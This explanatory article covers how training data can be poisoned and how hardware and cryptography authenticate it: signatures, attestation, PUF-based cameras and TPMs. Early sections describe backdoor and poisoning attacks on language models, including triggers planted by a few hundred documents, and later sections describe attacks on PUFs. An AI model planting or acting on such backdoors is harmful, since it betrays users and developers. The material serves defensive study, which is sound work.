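# Trusted and untrusted training data: how hardware and cryptography establish that data is authentic, and what that leaves unproved

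## What makes training data trusted

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour from examples, called training data. To build a spam filter, for instance, a developer gathers emails that people have marked as spam or ordinary mail, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its answers fit those marks. Anyone who can change the examples can therefore change the model without touching its code. In research on this problem, trusted data means data that a learner treats as free of manipulation, and untrusted data means data that an adversary may have altered, fabricated or chosen. Data of either kind may or may not be clean, meaning actually free of manipulated examples.

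Hardware and cryptography can establish a good deal about where a piece of data came from. Sensors and cameras can sign what they record, and dataset publishers can list fingerprints of their files. Data that passes these checks is authentic, which makes it easier to assume that "trusted" also means "clean". How far a developer can justifiably treat the data as clean depends on who might attack it and how.

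### Data poisoning and who might do it

Data poisoning changes a model's behaviour by tampering with the data it learns from. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that wants to hide its rival's promotional emails. The company sends the rival's customers large amounts of spam containing the rival's name. The customers' spam filter learns to treat the name as a sign of spam and starts moving the rival's legitimate promotions to the junk folder. The company does this by sending real emails through the ordinary channel, without breaking into the filter.

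The US standards agency, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Some poisoning lowers a model's overall accuracy, which its developer will usually notice. Other attacks make the model wrong only on a few chosen inputs, or plant a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In one well-known experiment that Cinà and colleagues describe, the trigger was a yellow sticker. The attackers added it to a small share of the training images and changed the labels on those images. The finished model classified ordinary traffic signs correctly, so it passed its tests, but it mistook a stop sign with a sticker for a speed-limit sign. Attackers can also leave the correct labels in place and slightly alter the content of the examples, which is called clean-label poisoning.

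A few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to compromise a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary prose, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. Gibberish is a mild harm, chosen because it is easy to measure, and the claim that the number of documents needed stays nearly constant is an extrapolation for models above 13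 billion parameters. But the team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned existing models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Vouching for 99.9% of a dataset therefore gives a developer little assurance against poisoning if an attacker can write the rest.

The person best placed to do this may be a contributor, such as the spammer above or someone whose web page a developer later collects. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) advises organisations to accept that any large dataset may contain adversarial content. Someone who owns a device or has broken into it can make it send whatever they like. Someone on the network between the device and the collector can forge readings, alter them, resend old ones or silently drop them, according to *Security Approaches for Data Provenance in the Internet of Things* (Faraj, Megías and Garcia-Alfaro, 2024).

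Another threat is the insider, who works where the data is stored, where people label it, or where the training runs. The US National Security Agency's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with partner agencies in four countries, tells organisations to guard data against insiders from the moment it arrives. Souly and colleagues say adversaries could also infiltrate the outside contractors who write fine-tuning data, though they note that nobody has studied this much.

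### Three meanings of "trusted"

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, is a computer-security reference document on how devices report their own state. It defines trust as a choice one makes about another system, and trustworthiness as a quality of that system that can inform the choice. In machine-learning papers, "trusted data" means data that someone has chosen to trust. That choice rests on three quite different grounds, and the papers often don't specify which.

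One reason to trust training data is that it comes from an authenticated source, meaning a device, person or organisation whose identity the developer has checked. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models* (2017), count data as trusted when, for instance, its source is in a tightly controlled setting. The identity check itself establishes authenticity, which means that the data comes from its stated source. Authentic data can still be poisoned. The same paper gives the example of a hacked Twitter account, where the record of which account posted a tweet is accurate even though the tweet is poisoned.

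People may also trust data because someone has inspected it. *META-SIFT* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) tested inspection with 48 professional annotators from three data-labelling companies. Three annotators checked each of sixteen sets of 1,000 images. A tenth of each set was poisoned, with a different attack for each set. The annotators caught about 92% of the examples where the attacker had changed only the label. Where the attacker had changed only the image, they missed more than 86%, when blind guessing would have missed about 90%. They also rejected 9% of the clean images. All the images came from one low-resolution collection, and people might do better on larger images. Inspectors have even less to look at when the data is a bare number, such as a temperature.

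The last ground for trusting data is assumption. Many defences against poisoning compare suspect data with a small reference set that they assume is clean. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) surveys defences that assume between 100 and 10,000 clean examples. Zeng and colleagues tested what happens when the reference set is not entirely clean. With one poisoned image among 100 reference images, the share of poison that one detector caught fell from 99.95% to 3.11%, whereas deleting images at random would have caught half. In their abstract, they report dramatic deterioration at under 1% contamination for all five defences they tested, which is a stronger claim than their figures support. One method for removing backdoors did break with 8 bad examples in 1,000, but they used 30 in 1,000 to break another, and a training method designed for noisy labels lost about nine percentage points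 of accuracy with 20 wrong labels in 100.

Han and colleagues conclude that some contamination is likely at these sizes, but the likelihood depends on how much of the data was poisoned to start with. If one image in a hundred is poisoned before inspection, and annotators miss altered images at the measured rates, a reference set of 100 approved images has about a 60% chance of containing at least one poisoned image. If the starting rate is one in ten thousand, the chance drops to roughly 1%. A developer seldom knows the starting rate. Software can do some of the selection. The method that Zeng and colleagues propose found fully clean subsets under a wide range of attacks, but it relies on poisoned examples being statistically different from clean ones.

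### One temperature reading, from sensor to training set

Hardware and cryptography are most useful for authenticating data, and a single sensor reading shows how the tools work together. Suppose a chemical plant trains a model to raise an alarm when its equipment malfunctions or comes under attack. Operators often retrain such detectors on data from the running plant, because its normal signals drift. NIST points out that an attacker can exploit this by imitating the signals of corrupted sensors during training, so that the detector later misses a real attack. The sensor on tank 4 produces the record "tank 4, 14:05, 71.3 °C", which a year later is one row in the training set.

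The simplest protection is a hash, a short fingerprint of the record that changes if any bit of the record changes. If the plant keeps the hash somewhere safe, anyone can recompute it later and compare. This establishes integrity, meaning that the data has not changed since the hash was computed. But computing a hash takes no secret, so if the stored hash is not protected, someone on the network who changes 71.3 to 64.0 can compute a hash of the new record and replace both.

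A message authentication code is computed with a secret key that the sensor shares with the plant's server. The sensor computes the code from the record and the key, and the server repeats the computation to check that the codes match. An attacker without the key cannot produce a matching code. But the server also holds the key and could have made the code itself, so the code gives a developer who buys the data from the plant no evidence that the record came from the sensor.

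A digital signature removes that weakness by using two keys, a private key that stays inside the sensor and a public key that anyone can have. NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) describes how the signer hashes the record and feeds the hash and the private key into a signing algorithm. To check the record, someone else hashes it again and uses the public key to test the signature against the new hash. The public key lets anyone check a signature but not create one. The standard also states that security depends on keeping the private key secret, and that a product that follows the standard may still be part of an insecure system. Sensor designers therefore put much of their effort into deciding where to keep the private key. They may store it in a trusted platform module, a separate security chip, or have the sensor derive it afresh from a physical unclonable function, a circuit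 whose output depends on random manufacturing variation.

Signatures also have to stay secure for as long as the data is in use. Future quantum computers could break the signature schemes in common use. The US government approved two replacement standards in August 2024, according to NIST's *Digital Signatures* page, and the NSA guidance recommends quantum-resistant signatures for training data.

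An old signature stays valid, so the person on the network can also record Monday's signed reading and send it again on Thursday. To prevent this, the sensor can include the time or a counter in the record before signing it. Faraj and colleagues call this property freshness. They found that most of the 40 papers they reviewed dealt with forged and altered data but tended to overlook replayed and dropped data.

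So far, the signature shows only that some private key signed the record. To connect the key with a sensor, the server needs a certificate, a signed statement by an authority that a public key belongs to a given device or organisation. The sensor's manufacturer can issue one in the factory, and the server then needs only the manufacturer's public key to recognise every sensor the company makes. The certificate identifies the device by something like a serial number. The plant's own records are what place the sensor on tank 4, and someone could make them wrong by unbolting the sensor and moving it.

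A genuine sensor with a genuine key will sign false data if an intruder has replaced its software. Secure boot guards against this by checking the software at start-up. A small program in read-only memory checks the maker's signature on the next program before running it, that program checks the one after, and the device won't run any program that fails the check. Birkholz and colleagues describe a related technique, usually known as measured boot, which records a hash of each program before it runs and leaves someone else to judge whether the programs can be trusted. In both techniques, no earlier component checks the first one in the chain. This first component is called the root of trust, and every other check depends on the assumption that it behaves correctly.

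Attestation reports the result outside the sensor. The sensor signs a report of what it is and which software it runs, a verifier compares the report with a list of approved values, and the server decides whether to accept the sensor's data. Birkholz and colleagues speak of a device being in a good state "for some value of 'good'". The qualification is needed because approved software can have bugs, and a report about what the sensor loaded at start-up will not show that an intruder later took over the running program.

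Once the record reaches the server, people start to change it. Someone converts 71.3 °C to 160.3 °F, a value the sensor never signed. Someone averages it with neighbouring readings, and someone else adds the label "normal". Under the NSA guidance, the organisation tracks these changes through provenance, the record of where data came from and what was done to it. It stores each changed version as a new entry, with the change written down, in a signed database that permits additions only, and it checks the database's certificate before every training run. Training software shuffles data from several suppliers together, so each record has to carry its origin with it. *Sentry* (2025) describes a scheme for this final step in which every data point carries its value, its label, a digest (hash) and its supplier's identity, and each supplier signs a digest of its entire dataset.

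### Five questions to ask of any record

Each of these tools establishes something different about the reading from tank 4, so an attacker may succeed without defeating all of them.

| Question | What can answer it | Who can still get past |
|---|---|---|
| Is the record unchanged since signing? | A signature check | Anyone who changed the data before signing |
| Did this device sign it? | The public key and its certificate | Anyone who has copied the private key |
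| Did the device run approved software? | Secure boot and attestation | Anyone who exploits a flaw in the approved software |
| Does the reading match what was there? | A second instrument, a guard, a visit to the tank | Anyone who can alter the scene and also mislead the second source |
| Are its label and its selection right for the task? | People who know the task, audits of labels and of gaps | An insider who labels or picks the data |

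Cryptography can establish what software a sensor ran, but not whether its reading matches the actual temperature of the tank, and better algorithms will not change that. A signature check uses only the record, the signature and the public key. Suppose the liquid is at 71.3 °C one afternoon and at 90 °C on another, when somebody has packed the probe in wet cloth until it registers 71.3. The sensor can produce the same record both times, so the signature check gives the same result, and no other computation on those inputs could distinguish the two afternoons. Attestation adds hashes of the sensor's software to the inputs, but those are also identical on both afternoons.

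This problem arises wherever a recorded value is supposed to represent something outside the record. *Attestream* (2026) describes a system in which the recipients of a data stream must register on a shared ledger the hash of a model they trained on it. The ledger confirms that a recipient registered a hash, but not that the hash came from a model, so a recipient willing to pay the transaction fee can register junk. The NSA guidance similarly warns that content credentials, which are signed metadata about the history of a photograph or other file, do not on their own let anyone determine whether the content is "true".

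Signatures do help establish whether a reading is true when a plant puts three sensors on the tank and compares them. If each sensor has its own key, an intruder who controls one cannot pose as all three. But the plant has to rely on knowledge of the tank to judge whether the three should agree and how much disagreement to tolerate. If the wet cloth covers all three probes, the plant gets three validly signed readings of the same false temperature.

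Signatures establish even less about whether labels are correct or how the data was selected. An engineer who signs the label "normal" leaves an audit trail, which Cinà and colleagues recommend because it lets an organisation find and exclude a malicious user after an attack. The signature identifies the engineer, but judging whether the tank was behaving normally at 14:05 takes someone who understands the tank. Selection is harder to detect because the evidence is missing from the data. If an insider deletes every reading from the nights when the cooling failed, all the remaining signatures still verify. A counter inside the records would expose the gap, but not the reason for it. If the plant had fitted sensors only to its healthiest tanks, the counter would show no gap.

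The rival company's spam also does well on the first three questions. Each message could carry a valid signature from its real sender and arrive unaltered from a computer running approved software, and the filter would still learn the wrong lesson from it. This may be why NIST, in its advice on poisoning that degrades a whole model, suggests provenance and integrity attestation for datasets that have already been sanitised. A signature applied at that point protects the cleaned data rather than whatever the contributors sent.

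## A camera node that derives its signing key from its own chip

A sensor often sits where strangers can reach it. If it keeps its private signing key in ordinary memory, someone can open the case, copy the key and sign invented readings that pass the signature check. A sensor with a physical unclonable function (PUF) reconstructs the key from its own chip at each start-up and does not store it while the power is off.

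Haider, Höberl and Rinner (2016), in *Trusted Sensors for Participatory Sensing and IoT Applications*, designed a sensor that derives its signing key from its own chip, and began building it as a camera. It was meant for projects that collect readings from volunteers' phones, where malware or a dishonest owner can alter a reading on its way from the sensor to the app. The sensor signs each reading before the phone's operating system receives it. Haider and Rinner (2018), in *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things*, extended the design to a complete camera node and measured its overhead. Both designs use a physically unclonable function (PUF) instead of a trusted platform module, which the papers describe as too expensive for small sensors.

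### From manufacturing differences to bits

No factory can make two transistors exactly alike. Most circuits work despite these differences, but a physical unclonable function (PUF) turns them into bits. Its input is called a challenge and its output a response. The same challenge should produce different responses on different chips.

The cheapest source of these bits is SRAM, the working memory in almost every digital chip. Each SRAM cell holds one bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits that turn 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. *Physical Vulnerabilities of Physically Unclonable Functions* (Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues, 2014) explains that a cell has no definite value when the power comes on, and the mismatch between its two inverters then pushes it towards 0 or 1. Most cells settle on the same value every time, so a chip that reads its memory before writing to it gets a pattern that no other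 chip shares.

A ring-oscillator PUF compares the speeds of two rings. Each ring is a loop with an odd number of inverters, so its signal keeps flipping at a rate that depends on the exact transistors. The circuit counts the flips in each ring and derives its output from the difference. An arbiter PUF instead sends two signals through a chain of stages at the same time. Each bit of the challenge determines whether the signals cross over or run straight on at one stage, and a circuit at the end outputs a bit showing which signal arrived first. With 64 stages there are 2⁶⁴ possible challenges.

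Engineers call a PUF weak if it has few challenges and strong if it has a huge number, regardless of how hard it is to break. Designers use weak PUFs, typically SRAM, to produce a secret key that stays inside the chip. They promote strong PUFs, such as the arbiter, for identifying devices without cryptography. A server records some challenges and responses at the factory, then later sends one of those challenges and checks the answer. The camera uses its PUF only to hold keys.

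Haider and Rinner tested three chips. In the SRAM of a small Atmel microcontroller, 3.4% of the start-up bits differed from a reference reading on average, and 7.2% in the worst reading. For an ARM Cortex-M4, the figures were 7.7% and 9.2%. They took both sets of readings at room temperature, so the results do not show how the SRAM behaves in cold or heat. The camera's main chip, a Zynq7010 that combines a processor with programmable circuitry, overwrites its SRAM at start-up, so they built 1,040 ring oscillators in the programmable part. Between 0 and 60 °C, the bits from these oscillators had an error rate of 3.6% on average and 7.0% at most. Responses from ten boards differed in 51.1% of their bits, close to the ideal of 50%.

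The responses were also lopsided. About 64% of the SRAM bits were ones, against 54% of the oscillator bits.

### Getting the same key every time

A signing key with one wrong bit is useless, so the sensor needs an error-correcting code. Such a code represents data as longer strings, called codewords, that differ from one another in many places. A decoder can repair a damaged codeword by replacing it with the nearest valid one. The simplest such code is a repetition code, which writes a key bit of 1 as 1111111 and a 0 as 0000000.

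The 2018 design combines a code of this general kind with the PUF in what cryptographers call the code-offset construction. A trusted authority enrols each sensor once, in a secure place:

1. It sends the PUF a challenge and reads the response r.
2. It generates a key pair for the sensor and encodes the private key k as a codeword C.
3. It computes the helper data W = r ⊕ C, where ⊕ compares two strings bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. The sensor keeps W in ordinary memory.
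4. It issues the sensor a certificate for the public key.

At every later start-up, the sensor repeats the challenge and gets a slightly different response, r′. It computes r′ ⊕ W, which equals the original codeword with errors exactly where r′ differs from r. The decoder corrects these errors and recovers k.

Suppose the response is 1011001 and the key bit is 1. The helper data is then 1011001 ⊕ 1111111 = 0100110. The next morning, one response bit has flipped and the PUF returns 1011101. XORing that with the helper data gives 1111011, and since six of the seven bits are ones, the decoder returns 1. A thief who copies the helper data to another camera can't use it to recover the key, because the other chip has a different response.

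In the 2016 design, the authority picks a random codeword, and the sensor recovers its original response and hashes it to obtain the key. In the 2018 version, the key comes from outside the sensor and the response only masks it, so the authority has held a copy of every private key it enrolled. Haider and Rinner acknowledge that a compromised authority would destroy all the guarantees, and they reduce the risk by keeping the authority offline.

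How often the decoder fails depends on the error rate and the code. If each response bit is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, and the code can repair up to t errors in a block of n bits, the probability of failure for one block is

P_fail = 1 − Σ_{i=0..t} C(n,i) pⁱ (1−p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i bits out of n. The sum adds up the probabilities of all the repairable cases. A 7-bit repetition code can repair three errors. At a bit error rate of 10%, which is what the 2018 design allows for, it gets a key bit wrong about 0.27% of the time. But a 128-bit key needs 128 correct blocks, so the whole key fails in about 30% of start-ups. The target in both papers is one failure in a million.

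The distinction between a block and a key also matters for the figures in the 2016 paper. Haider and colleagues chose a more efficient code, BCH, which stores 6 key bits in 31 response bits. They report a failure rate of about 1.3 in ten million at a 2% error rate, which meets their target. But that rate is for one block. A 128-bit key takes 22 blocks, so it would fail about three times in a million. At the 1.4% error rate they measured at room temperature, the key would meet the target.

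### What error correction reveals

Stronger codes also reveal more about the response. The helper data is public, and a code that stores k key bits in n response bits can reveal up to n − k bits of information about the response. In the seven-bit example, anyone who reads W knows that the response is either W or W with every bit reversed, which removes six of the seven bits of uncertainty. If zeros and ones are equally likely, an attacker can still only guess the key bit.

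When SRAM cells start as ones 64% of the time, an attacker can do better than a coin toss at guessing the key bit by counting the ones in W. If most of the bits are ones, W is probably the response itself, which means the key bit is 0. For independent cells, this guess is right about 78% of the time. More repetition makes the key more reliable but also easier to guess. At a 10% error rate, a repetition code would need 31 response bits per key bit to meet the one-in-a-million target, and the attacker's guess would then be right about 95% of the time.

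Haider and Rinner mainly used a larger BCH code instead of simple repetition. It stores 57 key bits in 492 response bits and can repair 85 errors, but its helper data can reveal up to 435 bits. The 2016 paper describes a test that subtracts this possible leak from the response's min-entropy, a measure of how hard the response is to guess, and checks that enough remains for the key. A block of 492 SRAM bits with the measured bias has a min-entropy of only about 320 bits, less than the possible leak, so the test guarantees none of the key bits. For the camera's ring oscillators, it guarantees about 3 bits of each 57-bit block. That figure assumes independent bits, but the 2018 design compares its 1,040 oscillators in 1,039 overlapping pairs. The 2016 design used each oscillator only once.

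The reported measurements therefore don't establish that the camera's key is secret, although this is a worst-case calculation and doesn't give an attacker a practical way to find the key. The smaller 2016 code does much better, with about 5 guaranteed bits in every 6, but it can't handle a 10% error rate.

Karimian (2026), in *Cross-Layer Roots of Trust*, describes the same trade-off in keys derived from fingerprints and other body measurements, where tolerating more errors can leak more information and keeping only the most stable features can shorten the key. Some recent designs keep only the most stable features. *SRAM-based Physically Unclonable Function using Lightweight Hamming-Code Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) describes a sensor that harvests its own energy and has too little power for heavy decoding. During enrolment, its designers switch it on and off up to 300 times and record which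 memory cells are most stable. The sensor then reads only those cells and uses a simple error-correcting code that repairs a single error. This saves energy and needs less redundancy, but it relies on the chosen cells staying stable as the chip ages and the weather changes.

### Signing and starting up

After recovering its key, the camera in the simpler version of the 2018 prototype computes a message authentication code over each raw frame and signs that code with BLS, an elliptic-curve signature scheme. BLS signatures are short, which suits a small device, but an attacker with a large quantum computer could forge them.

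Compressing a raw frame after signing it invalidates the signature, so Haider and Rinner built a second version, which they call a secure node, that processes the video before signing it. The node compresses the video and, when it detects motion, encrypts each frame and computes a code over it. It then signs the codes for the whole clip together, so that nobody can reorder or remove frames unnoticed. The signature also covers what they call a "timestamp", which is a hash of the camera's identity and an event counter. It can expose a replayed clip but can't show what time of day the camera recorded it.

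| Measured cost at 640 × 480 pixels | Signing raw frames | Secure node |
|---|---|---|
| Time per frame | 8.8 ms | 27 ms |
| Extra data stored | 233 bytes | 691 bytes |
| Logic gates for the PUF | 1,384 | 2,492 |

Even the slower version could handle 37 frames per second, more than the 30 that the image sensor delivers. Recovering the keys takes up to a tenth of a second, but this happens only at start-up. The gate counts are less informative because they include the ring oscillators but not the counters or the error correction. In the 2016 prototype, the whole key generator took up 22% of the chip's lookup tables, the basic units of its programmable logic.

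The camera protects its software with secure boot, which runs checks from the first loader through the operating system to the applications. The 2016 paper proposed using a PUF-derived key for this process, but the prototype uses keys stored permanently in the Zynq chip, two of them secret. The PUF could hardly supply the key, because its ring oscillators don't exist until the first loader has configured the chip's programmable circuitry. The camera therefore still depends on the kind of stored secrets that the PUF was supposed to make unnecessary.

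Secure boot does not protect the keys once the camera is running. The processor then holds them in its cache while it runs Linux and standard libraries, any of which may have flaws that an intruder could exploit. *Securing Cloud-Based IoT Applications with Trustworthy Sensing* (2017), by the same two researchers, excludes attacks on running firmware on the grounds that nobody has enough economic motive to mount them on every sensor. That argument is weaker for training data, because one compromised camera could produce 250 pictures in under ten seconds, as many as the poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiment.

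Haider and Rinner also offer contributors anonymity. The phone can replace a sensor's signature with a cryptographic proof that some enrolled sensor made a valid one. This adds 520 bytes to a photograph with a location, which is about 900 kilobytes, and 400 bytes to an 82-byte location reading. If a sensor turns out to be compromised, a developer who trained on anonymous readings can't find that sensor's readings and remove them.

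### The wire between the lens and the key

The camera's PUF identifies the Zynq chip, but the pixels come from an image sensor on a separate module. Someone with access to the inside of the case could disconnect the image sensor and feed invented pixels into the same connector. The Zynq chip would be untouched, so it would recover the correct key and sign the invented pixels.

One remedy is to put the PUF in the image sensor. Haider and colleagues describe a design by Cao and others (2015) that uses fixed pattern noise, which is slight, permanent differences in brightness between pixels that should look identical. The circuit compares the noise in selected pairs of pixels, and each comparison gives one bit. Together, the bits identify the light-sensitive chip itself. But if a separate controller does the signing, the bits have to travel over the same wire as the pictures, and the 2016 paper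 assumes that no attacker can interfere with that wire. An attacker who could interfere with it might let the genuine sensor supply the identifying bits and then substitute the pictures.

Rosenfeld, Gavas and Karri (2010) proposed a more thorough solution, the sensor PUF, whose response depends on both the challenge and the quantity being sensed. A light-sensing PUF would respond differently to the same challenge in dim and bright light. A recipient that has recorded how that particular chip responds at known light levels can work out the light level from the response. The response serves as both the measurement and the proof of origin, so an attacker has no separate reading to replace.

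Enrolling a sensor PUF is more laborious, because someone has to record or model the chip's behaviour across the whole range of the measured quantity as well as across many challenges. The responses must also leave the chip, so an attacker can collect them and try to learn the pattern. A sensor PUF measures whatever light reaches it, so a false scene in front of the lens still produces a genuine response. Haider and Rinner state that their own design does not address faked events either.

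### Predicting a strong PUF

"Unclonable" originally meant that nobody, including the manufacturer, could build a second chip with the same behaviour. But an attacker can impersonate a chip that has a strong PUF without building a copy, by using a program that predicts its responses. *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions* (Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues, 2010) showed that machine learning can produce such a program from a sample of challenges and responses.

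The arbiter PUF is an easy target because its enormous set of responses depends on very few numbers. Each stage adds a small delay to one signal or the other, and the final response is simply the sign of the total:

response = sign(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ + wₖ₊₁)

The x values are +1 or −1, and anyone can calculate them from the challenge. The w values are the chip's hidden delays. A 64-stage arbiter has 65 of them, and finding them is a standard machine learning problem. With 640 observed challenge-response pairs, Rührmair and colleagues trained a model in 0.01 seconds that predicted 95% of new responses. With 18,050 pairs and 0.6 seconds, the accuracy rose to 99.9%. A real arbiter PUF reproduces only about 95% of its own earlier responses when the temperature changes by 45 °C, so a server that tolerates such changes would have trouble telling even the 95% model from the chip.

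Designers had already tried to hide the pattern by running several arbiters side by side and combining their outputs with XOR, so an observer sees only whether an odd number of them returned 1. Adding arbiters made the pattern harder to learn. For 64 stages and 99% accuracy, four arbiters took 12,000 pairs and under four minutes to learn, while six took 200,000 pairs and 31 hours on an ordinary computer. But designers can't keep adding arbiters, because each one adds errors that soon make the combined output too unreliable to use. Those experiments used simulated chips, sometimes with artificial errors. *PUF Modeling Attacks on Simulated and Silicon Data*, a follow-up by Rührmair, Sölter and colleagues, extended the work to real chips.

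Attackers have continued to break new PUF designs. Fei, Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Unified Framework for Qualifying Security Boundary of PUFs Against Machine Learning Attacks* that the interpose PUF was introduced in 2018 and broken in 2020, and that a design with mixed feed-forward loops lasted from 2020 to 2024. Some large XOR designs withstood ordinary machine learning but were broken by attackers who also analyzed the noise in the responses. If a response flickers between 0 and 1, the two signals arrived at nearly the same time, which reveals more about the delays than a steady response does. Light-based PUFs are vulnerable too. In *Linear and non-linear machine learning attacks on physical unclonable functions*, Lachner (2023) almost perfectly predicted the responses of a simulated PUF that shines light through randomly placed particles, and also succeeded with data from a real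 one.

Claims that new PUF designs are secure still tend to rest on failed attacks. *Design and Development of an ML/DL Attack Resistance of RC-Based PUF* (2026) reports that five kinds of learning model memorised their training pairs almost perfectly but predicted at most 53.3% of the bits in new responses, where guessing would get about half. That is encouraging, but a different attack might still work. Earlier PUFs had similar results until someone found an attack suited to the circuit.

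Fei and colleagues want to replace this kind of evidence with a calculation that doesn't depend on any learning method. They simulate a million or more random chips of a given design, group the ones that agree on all the responses an attacker has seen, and measure how much each group also agrees on new challenges. Strong agreement means that the attacker could predict the new responses from the observed ones. For a toy arbiter with three stages, an attacker who has seen three responses can predict a fourth correctly about seven times in ten. The approach allows different designs to be compared, but each extra response roughly halves the number of simulated chips that still match, so after twenty responses only about one chip in a million is left. It also considers only challenges and responses, so it doesn't cover an attacker who studies the noise.

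None of this directly threatens the camera's key. A modelling attack needs a supply of responses, and a PUF used to store keys keeps its responses inside the chip. Rührmair and colleagues say that purely numerical attacks are "not relevant" to weak PUFs with a single challenge, such as SRAM. Ring oscillators are an intermediate case. When used as a strong PUF, they are easy to model, because an attacker who learns how the oscillators rank by speed can predict every comparison. But the camera always makes the same comparisons and never publishes the results, so the attacker would first have to tap signals inside the chip.

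### Reading and copying a key-storage PUF

PUFs that store keys are vulnerable to physical attacks. Helfmeier, Boit and colleagues (2013) made what they believed was the first physical clone of a PUF, copying an SRAM PUF that they had built as a demonstration. They read its start-up pattern, then used a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rebuild microscopic circuits, to change a second chip's cells until they started up in the same pattern. A slide from *Invasive PUF Analysis* (Nedospasov, Helfmeier and colleagues, 2013) shows that they made the clone by trimming individual transistors, and that the memory continued to work normally.

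An attacker who wants to forge sensor data doesn't need to clone the chip. Once they know its start-up pattern, they can combine it with the public helper data and compute the private key on any computer. Helfmeier and colleagues (2014) show that an infrared laser can make the SRAM contents of a microcontroller visible, from which they could recover the full response. They add that an attacker can also probe the registers that hold the response, or wait until the chip has decrypted its data and read that instead. Such probing would also threaten the ring-oscillator camera.

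Haider and Rinner rely on the PUF to reveal such intrusions. They argue that any tampering with the chip changes the PUF's response, so the camera derives the wrong key and its signatures stop verifying. They take this property from earlier literature and report no tampering test of their own. For SRAM, however, Helfmeier and colleagues report that an attacker can remove as much as 99% of a chip's thickness without altering the response, and they describe tamper evidence as "generally assumed and seldom verified". They also identify a conflict between design goals, because manufacturers want a response that survives heat, cold and ageing, and such a response is likely to survive tampering too.

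Some attacks don't require opening the chip. SRAM keeps its contents for a moment after the power goes off, and Oren, Sadeghi and Wachsmann (2013), in *On the Effectiveness of the Remanence Decay Side-Channel to Clone Memory-based PUFs*, used this to copy SRAM PUFs on two purpose-built chips. The attacker fills the memory with known values and interrupts the power so briefly that only some cells return to their natural start-up state. The attacker then compares the device's behaviour after slightly longer and longer interruptions to work out the secret pattern a few cells at a time. The attack depends on the device also using the same memory for ordinary work, which is what makes SRAM PUFs cheap. The camera's ring oscillators have no stored contents to fade, but Haider and Rinner warn that reconstructing the key at every start-up gives off electrical and electromagnetic signals from which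 an attacker could recover part of it. They list known countermeasures but don't build any into the prototype.

The most direct defence against physical attack is to make the PUF's response depend on the chip's surroundings. A coating PUF measures a protective layer over the circuit, so drilling or thinning the layer changes the key, and Helfmeier and colleagues judge that physical read-out would not work against it. Oren and colleagues suggest using the fading of memory as a defence against cloning. Other researchers are looking to replace SRAM, which is still the most widely available kind according to *Using Preformed Resistive Random Access Memory* (2025). That paper builds a strong PUF from resistive memory, partly because an SRAM PUF has so few responses that an attacker who controls the challenges could reconstruct all of them, even from hashes. The camera avoids that weakness by never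 letting an outsider choose the challenge.

An attacker may also find the key by exploiting how a device uses it. *Attack on a PUF-based Secure Binary Neural Network* (2025) describes an attack on a scheme that protected a small neural network by swapping the columns of its weights according to a PUF key. The attackers searched for the key one block at a time, without attacking the PUF itself, and recovered it with over 85% accuracy. That was enough to bring the network's performance to within 2% of the original. The camera is better protected against this kind of attack because its signature scheme has a mathematical proof of security, and a key that is only 85% correct can't produce a valid signature.

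## A sensor built around a trusted platform module

A trusted platform module (TPM) is a security chip that stores keys, records the software a device has loaded, and signs reports about that record. Most business computers have contained one since the early 2000s, so a sensor designer can buy a TPM instead of building key storage into a new chip. Haider and Rinner considered TPMs too expensive for small sensors, but researchers at Portland State University and Australia's national science agency built a sensor around one to collect data from members of the public who might be lying.

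### Keys, registers and quotes

A TPM acts only when the device's software sends it a command. *Trusted Platform Module Evolution* (Osborn and Challener, 2013) explains that a TPM could add no more than a dollar to the cost of a PC. It has little memory and permanently stores only a few keys, including the storage root key. When software asks for a new signing key, the TPM generates it, encrypts the private half so that only its own storage root key can decrypt it, and returns the encrypted copy for the software to keep on disk. To sign something, the software sends the copy back and the TPM decrypts it internally, so the private key leaves the chip only in encrypted form.

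Each TPM also has an endorsement key that identifies the chip. According to *Software Abstractions for Trusted Sensors* (Liu, Saroiu and colleagues, 2012), the manufacturer puts this key into the chip and signs a certificate for it. The device then uses the endorsement key to obtain certificates for the attestation keys it signs with.

The TPM keeps its record of software in platform configuration registers, each the size of one hash. Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only extend the register, using a formula that appears in TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, the documentation of an open-source project for start-up firmware:

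new value = H(old value ‖ H(data))

Here H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. Suppose a register starts at 0 and the device loads a bootloader B, then an application A. The register ends at H(H(0 ‖ H(B)) ‖ H(A)). Changing one bit of B changes the result, and so does loading A first. An intruder who has loaded an altered bootloader can keep extending the register, but would have to break the hash function to return it to the expected value.

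Measured boot stores its hashes in these registers. An altered bootloader could report a false hash for the application, but the program that ran before it has already recorded the bootloader's own hash. Nothing checks the first program, the root of trust, so Osborn and Challener want it to be completely write-protected.

A remote server reads the record by asking for a quote:

1. The server sends the device a nonce, a random number that it has not used before.
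2. Software on the device passes the nonce to the TPM and names an attestation key.
3. The TPM hashes the register values together with the nonce and signs the result.
4. The server checks the signature and compares the registers with the values that approved software would produce.

The nonce stops the device from sending a quote that it saved before an intruder changed its software.

### Signing beside the sensor or inside it

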